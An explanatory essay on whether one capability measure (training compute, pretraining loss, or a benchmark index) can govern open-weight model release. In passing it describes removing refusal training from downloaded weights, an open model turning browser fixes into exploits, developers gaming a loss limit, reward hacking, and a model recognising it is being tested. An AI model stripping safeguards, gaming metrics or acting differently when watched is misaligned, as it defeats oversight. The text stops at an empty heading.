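# Can one capability score decide which AI models are safe to release as open weights?

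## Open-weight release and the argument for a single threshold

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine what a model produces from a given input. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and people can use it only through a service that the developer can monitor, change or withdraw. Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen are families of open-weight models, while Claude is a closed model.

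Publishing a model's weights spreads its benefits widely but leaves the developer unable to stop harmful uses, so developers and governments need a way to decide which models to publish. Many proposals assume that a single scale of capability can rank all models, and that those below some point on the scale are safe to release.

Open weights are narrower than open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, both of which are needed to rebuild the model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to releases of weights, code and data together. The step that matters for a release rule is making the weights available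 for download, because the developer then loses several kinds of control at once.

### What a developer gives up

Nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that anyone who kept a copy can go on using it or upload it elsewhere. The operator of a service can fix a flaw for every user, whereas the publisher of weights can only offer a new version, and people who prefer the old one can keep it. A developer who has doubts about releasing a model can keep it closed for now and still publish the weights later.

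Releasing the weights also ends monitoring. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company that hosts a model can check who its users are, limit how fast they send requests, block accounts and shut down misuse. None of these controls work on a model running on somebody else's machine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds that the developer cannot trace a case of misuse back to its source. A provider that notices abuse of its closed service can respond, although users still trick such services into giving forbidden answers and a thief could steal the weights.

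Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo this by retraining them. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples is enough, and an attacker who has none can prompt the model to write them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of variants with the refusals removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025. Only one skilled team needs to remove a model's refusals, because once it publishes the result, people without those skills can download it.

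People who download a model can also add to it by training it on new material, connecting it to tools or merging it with other models, often for ordinary reasons. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. This freedom is much of the reason for publishing weights, and it is also useful for cyber defence. When an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reports that staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines.

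Someone who has a model's weights may not be able to run it. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its very large model Kimi K3, and Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the chips for Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more. Small models run on a personal computer. For now, therefore, mainly well-funded actors can misuse the largest open-weight models, though hardware costs are little evidence of how long that will last.

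### Capability, propensity, hazard and risk

The definitions here follow the glossary of Bengio and colleagues. Pretraining is the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding desirable outputs. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data to adapt a model to a task or make it more useful in general. It is also the usual way to change a model after downloading it. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from causing harm, whether it is inside the weights, like refusal training, or outside them, like a filter that screens requests and answers. A benchmark is a standardised test used to compare models on a fixed set of tasks.

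Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a report of an October 2026 case in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. A fix shows an expert where the flaw was, so anyone who works backwards from it before users get the update can attack their browsers.

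*Capability* is what a model can do, and how well, under given conditions. For example, GLM 5.3 can turn a fix into an attack. *Propensity* is what a model tends to do. GLM 5.3 may comply or refuse when asked directly for an attack, and it may or may not attack a browser unasked while working on a wider task. Refusal training lowers the propensity but can leave the capability unchanged. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. Here, the hazard is that criminals could use the capability to take over people's browsers before the update arrives. *Risk* is how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. It depends on how many attackers have the model and know how to use it, how long users wait for the update, and what they keep on their machines. The risk falls if the browser's maker ships its fixes sooner, even if GLM 5.3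 hasn't changed.

Writers on AI often blur "capability" and "propensity". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes a similar complaint about "hazard", "risk" and "threat". The distinction between capability and propensity matters in practice for closed models. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint research agenda, capability tests help to identify hazards, and propensity tests help to estimate how likely a capability is to cause harm. Propensity tests are much less informative for open weights, because someone who downloads a model that refuses harmful requests can retrain it to comply. Tse and colleagues therefore want assessors to consider the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, regardless of how the model behaves at release.

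So debates about release are largely about capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that model providers commonly use capability as a proxy for risk. However, inferring risk from capability requires an argument with several steps.

### The argument in four premises

A general score is a single number meant to represent a model's overall capability. The single-scale rule allows a model to be released as open weights if and only if its general score is below a set limit.

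1. Models can be ordered on one scale of capability.
2. Dangerous abilities rise with position on that scale.
3. A model's position at release limits what it can do afterwards.
4. A fixed point on the scale separates acceptable from unacceptable risk.

Therefore developers may release the weights of models below that point.

Calling a model "below" the threshold only makes sense if premise 1 holds. Suppose one model is better at chemistry and another at programming. The scale must still rank one above the other or rank them equally, and that ranking must mean something beyond the arithmetic that produced it. Whoever builds the scale has to decide how much each ability counts, or find a reason in the data to let one number represent them all.

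Premise 2 ties the scale to harm. A danger area is a kind of ability that evaluators test because it could enable severe harm, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. The rule requires that, in each danger area, a model's general score *s* sets a ceiling on how dangerous the model can be, and that this ceiling rises with *s*. It would not be enough for stronger models to be more dangerous on average, because each release concerns one particular model, and a single exception below the limit could do the damage that the rule exists to prevent.

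Developers measure the score before release, and downloaders then have years to modify the model. Premise 3 allows for such changes, provided they can add only a known amount to the score. If no modification can raise a score by more than *m*, and the danger begins at *c*, a regulator can set the limit at *c* − *m* so that later modifications cannot take a model past *c*. Tse and colleagues make a similar allowance in their framework, which has separate thresholds for separate dangers. They say an open-weight model should count as having crossed a threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one.

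Premise 4 moves the argument from a claim about models to a claim about risk. In the Firefox case, risk depended partly on browser makers and their users. According to the premise, one number can be enough even when risk depends partly on other people. A cautious regulator might try to make this true by setting the threshold low enough for the worst conditions likely to arise, but that would hold back some models that would have done no harm.

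The conclusion needs all four premises, and it supports only half of the rule, permitting releases below the limit. Forbidding every release above the limit needs a further premise, that all those models are too dangerous. This requires a lower bound on their dangerous ability, as well as an upper bound for models below the limit. Someone could accept the limit as a safe harbour, below which developers may publish without further review, and still want models above it to be considered case by case.

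### Why one limit appeals

The rule's simplicity has some value when different people must apply it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that thresholds be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. Comparing a score with a limit meets that standard about as well as anything could.

A government can also state the limit in advance, so a company planning to train a model can estimate whether it will be free to publish the result. That is harder under rules based on "reasonable care" or "acceptable risk", and AI Frontiers complains that legislators, agencies and courts interpret those phrases very differently. Legal exemptions for models trained with little computing power already set a limit in advance.

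A single limit would also give models of similar capability the same release decision, whichever company built them. At present, Özcan and colleagues write, one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes its equivalent after minimal evaluation. The release of gpt-oss came close to such a case. OpenAI delayed it for more tests, fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already in circulation. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

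Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took a related position in July 2026. It called for mandatory safety testing of all "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed, and spoke favorably of proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. Under this approach, the threshold determines only which models must be tested, and the release decision depends on the results. A general score therefore matters much less than it does under the single-scale rule. Both approaches are attractive because they apply one threshold to everyone and most developers can ignore it.

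Another reason to want a general score is that direct tests can miss harmful capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests cannot, in general, rule out a given harmful capability. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), says that established methods cannot estimate worst-case risk with high confidence. If a test for biological weapons skill may miss that skill, knowing that the model is weak at nearly everything offers some reassurance, since a model that cannot follow a long plan presumably cannot carry out an attack that requires one.

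### "GPT-4-level" and "six months behind"

People who call a model "GPT-4-level" rely on the first premise of the single-scale rule, even if they have never heard of the rule, because they are using a model's name to mark a point on a scale. The newsletter SemiAnalysis calculates such a scale explicitly. It sets the best result of each period to 100, averages four benchmarks with equal weight, and reports that DeepSeek V3, at 94.1, matched GPT-4o, at 95.5.

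"Six months behind the frontier" expresses a gap in capability as a length of time. This open-closed lag is the number of months between the release of an open-weight model and the earlier release of the first closed model to score as high. Epoch AI has put it at three months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. For cyber ability alone, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in July 2026 (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). These estimates come from different dates as well as different tests.

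Both phrases have appeared in decisions about release. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, expected the US government to ban, or delay indefinitely, any open-weight model meaningfully above the level of GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Lambert thinks a ban would be a mistake, but assumes in the forecast that these three models from three companies are at roughly the same level. AI Frontiers describes an unspoken consensus among American companies in 2025: "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than closed models, including GPT-5, which the company released two days later.

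The two phrases imply different rules. "Nothing above GPT-4" sets a fixed limit, as premise 4 requires. "Stay six months behind" sets a limit that rises whenever a closed model improves, so a model too dangerous to publish in January may be publishable by July even though the model itself hasn't changed. A defender of the moving limit needs a different fourth premise, about what people can already do with the models they have.

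### The stakes in 2026

The choice of rule has become pressing because open-weight models are strong and many of the strongest come from outside the United States. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models of September 2026, all of them Chinese. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. The Wire China reports that within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for one kind of programming. Moonshot published the weights eleven days later, after which no American limit could recall the copies.

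Governments have not agreed on where a limit should lie, or whether to have one. In August 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the US government's new voluntary safety review of frontier models would exempt open-weight models from American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. Three months later, Tse and colleagues wrote that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models did not yet exist. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM 5.3 first, then offered it as a service, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI set this procedure itself, and no common standard requires other developers to follow it.

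## Training compute and prediction loss as the scale

Two proposed scales come from the training process, so a developer can place a model on them without testing what it can do. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text at the end of the first training stage. Lawmakers have based their thresholds on compute, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on loss. Either number ranks models, as premise 1 requires, but it is harder to show that a model's rank limits what it can do.

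### Counting operations

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the total from the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, *D*:

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes roughly twice as many, or 4 more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

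Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models *N* is the number used. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 came out five months after that Llama model and beat it on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own comparison.

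Training compute is a less informative measure of a model's capability when the model learns from another model. Generating a token takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so generating a trillion tokens of training text with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 2% of the compute Meta used to train it. A smaller model trained on this text benefits from all of Llama's training, but its own training compute includes at most the compute used to generate the text.

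### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The total covers pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The provider must notify the European Commission but may argue that its model is an exception.

Providers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence normally don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or supply documentation to companies that build on the model. Above the threshold, they lose this exemption and must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, though there is less to protect once the weights are public. By the rule of thumb, Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold and DeepSeek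 V3 is below it, although V3 is the stronger model.

The Commission can correct for such cases by designating a model that falls below the compute threshold. Under the Act, the Commission should consider the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and how many businesses and people use it.

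American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above that threshold, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An export rule issued that month would have required licences to export the weights of closed models above the same threshold, but it exempted published weights. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025.

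California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models must publish transparency reports, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The compute total includes fine-tuning and later modifications, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A California Assembly analysis lists excluding models below the compute threshold among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

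New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ figure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. None of these laws forbids anyone to publish weights. They use compute to decide who must document, test and report, which is a much narrower question than what is safe to release.

### Compute as a filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best case for using training compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve scrutiny. Compute correlates with capability, because models trained with more of it have generally predicted text better and been able to do more. A developer can easily calculate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute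 is the most suitable initial filter, but that regulators should not use it alone to choose safety measures and should rely on evaluations for that.

The single-scale rule uses compute to make the kind of decision that Heim and Koessler leave to evaluations. Early measurement still helps companies plan, but it otherwise loses much of its advantage at release, because by then evaluators can test the model itself.

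Like the release rule, even a modest filter can miss a dangerous model that falls below the limit. Nobody then has to examine the model further, and releasing its weights cannot be undone.

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such mistakes would be common. The relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and newer small models had already overtaken older large ones. In one of Hooker's examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Developers were also improving models with methods that add little or nothing to training compute, such as giving a model tools or letting it reason at length before answering. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

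That was partly a forecast in 2024, and it has held up well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Yet Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its general capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. At roughly that time, developers turned to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and to more reinforcement learning.

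The strongest evidence against training compute as the scale came from Anthropic. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, also reports an explanation from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He said better methods have driven so much of recent progress that total training compute is now a much weaker guide to capability than loss is. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run.

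If Anthropic counts operations as the statute does, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under California law. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cover more of today's models, but any fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. A release rule with a fixed compute limit would therefore let developers publish more dangerous models every year. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit while guessing at improvements that companies keep secret.

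Compute remains scarce and important because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a proposal by California's officials to cap how much computing power a company may devote to having AIs do AI research. The legislature has not yet considered it. The cap would limit a company's activity but would not determine which finished models it may publish.

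### What loss measures

At each point in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on the token that does come next is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, its losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and its loss on the passage is their average, 1.15.

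Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here about 3.2. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. A model that predicted every token perfectly would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Developers measure pretraining loss on text kept out of the training data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text, since a model that predicts text well needs fewer bits to store it. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

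Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects the result of pretraining, not just one of the inputs. If a new training method produces a more capable model with the same number of operations, the loss will usually fall even though the compute total stays the same.

### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for prediction loss in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. He argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying intelligence, and that later steps, such as prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, draw out abilities already latent in it.

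The essay matches losses with abilities that OpenAI observed. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of ChatGPT. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Below 0.8, models became strong in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76 OpenAI's model began to resolve open mathematical problems one after another. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

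Pachocki's main argument rests on the fact that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers can test for a dangerous ability only if somebody has thought of it and written a test. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, and GPT-4 had little room left to improve on the ones researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Loss, by contrast, keeps falling as models improve, whichever abilities they gain. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

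This is a good reason to want a general measure alongside specific tests. If a model is much better at prediction than any earlier model, its evaluators should suspect that their tests are incomplete. But this warning doesn't indicate whether the new ability will be in mathematics or biological weapons, or how bad it could be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, also doubts how much of the jump in mathematics was due to the lower loss, since nearly everything about these models improves over time.

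Pachocki wants companies to agree on successive limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date.

This view of training would support premise 3 when applied to open weights. If later training only draws out what a model learned in pretraining, then a published model's loss limits what any downloader can ever get from it. A regulator could measure the loss once and would not need to account for later fine-tuning.

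### GPT-4.5 and o3

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own losses. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using loss as a limit. Some of the figures reported by 机器之心 appear below. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score that combines many benchmarks. Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

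| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.238 | 175.8 |
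| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI got most of that gain from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5 is larger and has a lower loss, but it scores 12 points below o3. A rule that barred every model with a loss under 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

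Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public versions, so small differences in index score between the two companies' models mean little. The unreleased August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and scores 1.6 points lower, but that gap is too small to support a conclusion. Neither problem affects the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3.

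Loss tracks the score much better when models are further apart. GPT-6.2 Astra has a far lower loss and a far higher score than any of the older OpenAI models in the table, as do the 2026 Claude models compared with the Sonnets. But models can also improve for a long time while loss hardly changes. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

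Pachocki concedes in his essay that reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. The skills o3 showed may have been latent in the pretrained model, and OpenAI may have needed time to draw them out. If so, the model's ceiling was at least 22 points above GPT-4o's performance at release, and a regulator could not have located that ceiling from the loss.

A regulator needs to know *m* from premise 3, the most that later training can add to a model's score. The step from GPT-4o to o3 is only 0.002 in loss, which suggests that later training adds almost nothing. On the index, however, *m* was at least 22 points, slightly more than the gap between o3, from April 2025, and Claude Fable 5, which scored 169.9 when it came out in June 2026. At that pace of progress, a regulator using a safety margin that wide would have to forbid the release of even some models more than a year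 behind the danger point.

A model's capability can rise quickly after pretraining. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and, a month later, R1, a reasoning model made from the same pretrained base. V3 scored 39% on a mathematics competition for American school students, and R1 scored 80%. DeepSeek had published the base model's weights with V3, so another well-equipped team could have done similar training on its own copy.

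Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's general conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A release rule needs an upper bound. A low loss can be a reason to think a model is powerful, and so to withhold it, but a high loss is a poor reason to think it is weak.

### Comparing and gaming the number

A regulator who accepted loss as a rough guide would still need to measure it the same way for every developer. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have nearly the same index score, but their losses are 0.761 and 0.243 because the companies use different text and units. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, which Pachocki admits is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. A new open-weight model trained mainly on biology could likewise predict OpenAI's code badly and still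 be dangerous.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. In the earlier example, the losses on four tokens added up to 4.6, an average of 1.15. If another model divided the same passage into five tokens and predicted it equally well, its total would still be 4.6, but its average would be 0.92, making it look better than it is. Dividing the total by the length of the passage in bytes removes this difference, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested reporting loss that way. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured one of its own models on OpenAI's test text and got 0.819, close to the result for the pretrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are comparable because both companies divide text in the same way. Such comparisons require a common test, which developers of open-weight models would also have to accept.

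A limit would also give developers a reason to raise their models' prediction loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to do this. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to the parameters late in training, and changing that schedule can leave the loss higher. They can also add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data. None of these changes necessarily weakens the model once reinforcement learning is over. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a company loses almost nothing by raising it. By contrast, a company that wants to look weak on a capability index has to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

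Anyone who downloads a pretrained model can measure its loss, and could also carry out the last part of training that the developer skipped. This makes cheating easier to discover, but it is harder to correct because the weights are already public. Some developers publish only a version that has been through later training, which often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text, so outsiders cannot measure the original loss.

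The gain in ability from a given drop in loss is also uncertain. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above 0, but nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects small reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that floor. The evaluator METR found in November 2026 that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early that year, without a comparable acceleration in the index. A regulator who had estimated the relationship between loss and ability in 2025 would have had to revise the estimate in 2026.

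### From limits on training to limits on release

Pachocki and Kaplan both discuss limits on frontier development, meaning how far a company should push its own models before it can monitor them properly. Neither proposes a rule for publishing weights, and several of their arguments apply differently to that decision.

Pachocki would let companies go past a limit once they had better ways to monitor AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Such a tool helps only a company that runs the model itself, so having it would justify training a stronger model but give no new reason to publish it. Loss is also available early, which helps a company decide whether to continue training before the risky stages begin. This matters less for release, because by then the company has a finished model to test.

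A cap on pretraining would probably lead companies to take smaller pretrained models and apply much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Mistakes in the rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score by improper means. Kaplan offers some evidence that larger pretrained models are better behaved. In Anthropic's automated audits, misalignment scores (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. The evidence is preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models also have a drawback, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

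For open weights, the change in incentives matters more than the misalignment scores, because anyone can retrain a published model to behave differently. If regulators used loss to decide what developers may publish, developers would have a strong incentive to take a pretrained model just inside the limit and improve it as much as possible, since the limit does not measure ability added after pretraining. People who download the model could then improve it further.

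Pachocki's argument about unknown abilities carries over best, and may be stronger for open-weight models than for the frontier models he wrote about. The first company to reach a loss of 0.69 will have little idea what to test for. An open-weight developer that gets there six months later can test for the abilities earlier models turned out to have before it publishes its own. OpenAI could help now, because it holds the test text and can download other developers' pretrained models. It could place those models on its own curve after adjusting for differences in tokens. The results could give reason to test some models more carefully, but a reassuring result would not show that the others are safe. The comparison would also help less when an open-weight model is the first to do something, as Kimi K3 briefly was on one programming leaderboard.

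Kaplan instead proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measurements of the finished model, including a capability index, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability index measured after all training would at least have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5.

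## One index built from many benchmarks, and how much it captures

The best-known capability index, Epoch AI's ECI, is the strongest candidate for the common scale that premise 1 requires. How well it works as that scale depends on how Epoch AI builds it and how much models differ in ways it leaves out.

### How Epoch fits the index

A single benchmark separates only models of medium strength, because weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%. Researchers also rarely run every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI, which is designed to handle both problems. Its dataset covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

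Their method gives each model *m* a capability, *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. It predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. The slope determines how fast scores climb around that point, and it is steep when the questions are all about equally hard. For example, take a model with a capability of 2.5 and three benchmarks with a slope of 3. The formula predicts nearly 100% on a benchmark of difficulty 0.5, 82% on one of difficulty 2 and 1% on one of difficulty 4.

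The fitting program starts with only the scores. It first sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, then compares the predicted scores with the real ones and adjusts all the numbers together until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. A small penalty discourages extreme values. A model gets a high capability if it scores well on benchmarks where most others score poorly, and a benchmark gets a high difficulty if strong models score poorly on it. Epoch can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both sets of tests. Ho and colleagues required at least four results per model, and Epoch still does.

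The predictions are good for such a simple formula. Ho and colleagues report that, on average, they account for 71% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The formula uses no information about release dates or training compute, yet it ranks models in roughly the order their users would expect.

### Two models with the same score

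Suppose Epoch had only two benchmarks, one for coding and one for interpreting images, each with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A gets 80% on coding and 40% on images, and Model B gets 40% on coding and 80% on images. Because the benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, the formula predicts the same score on both for any given model. If we ignore the small penalty, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 60%, which corresponds to a capability of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Both models get 0.41, although A solves twice as many coding problems as B. The difference between them shows up only in the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores, which the index leaves out.

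Real models have residuals of this kind. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different abilities. One section of their paper is headed "AI capabilities cannot be fully described by a single number", and they explain that they assumed otherwise to see whether the simplest version of their method would be informative.

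The tie between A and B also depends on which benchmarks Epoch included. If Epoch added a second coding benchmark just like the first, A's average would rise to 67% and B's would fall to 53%. Their capabilities would become 0.69 and 0.13, a gap of 0.56. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 a year on this scale, so one extra coding test would put A about a year ahead of B. A single addition matters far less with dozens of benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves still roughly doubles its weight without adding any new data.

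Averaging across benchmarks hides specialised ability. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their field. Under the single-scale rule, this is the dangerous kind of error, because a model that excels at one harmful task could fall below the limit. Epoch now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber ability, which together form a small capability profile. For example, a model could score 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index.

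### What a point means

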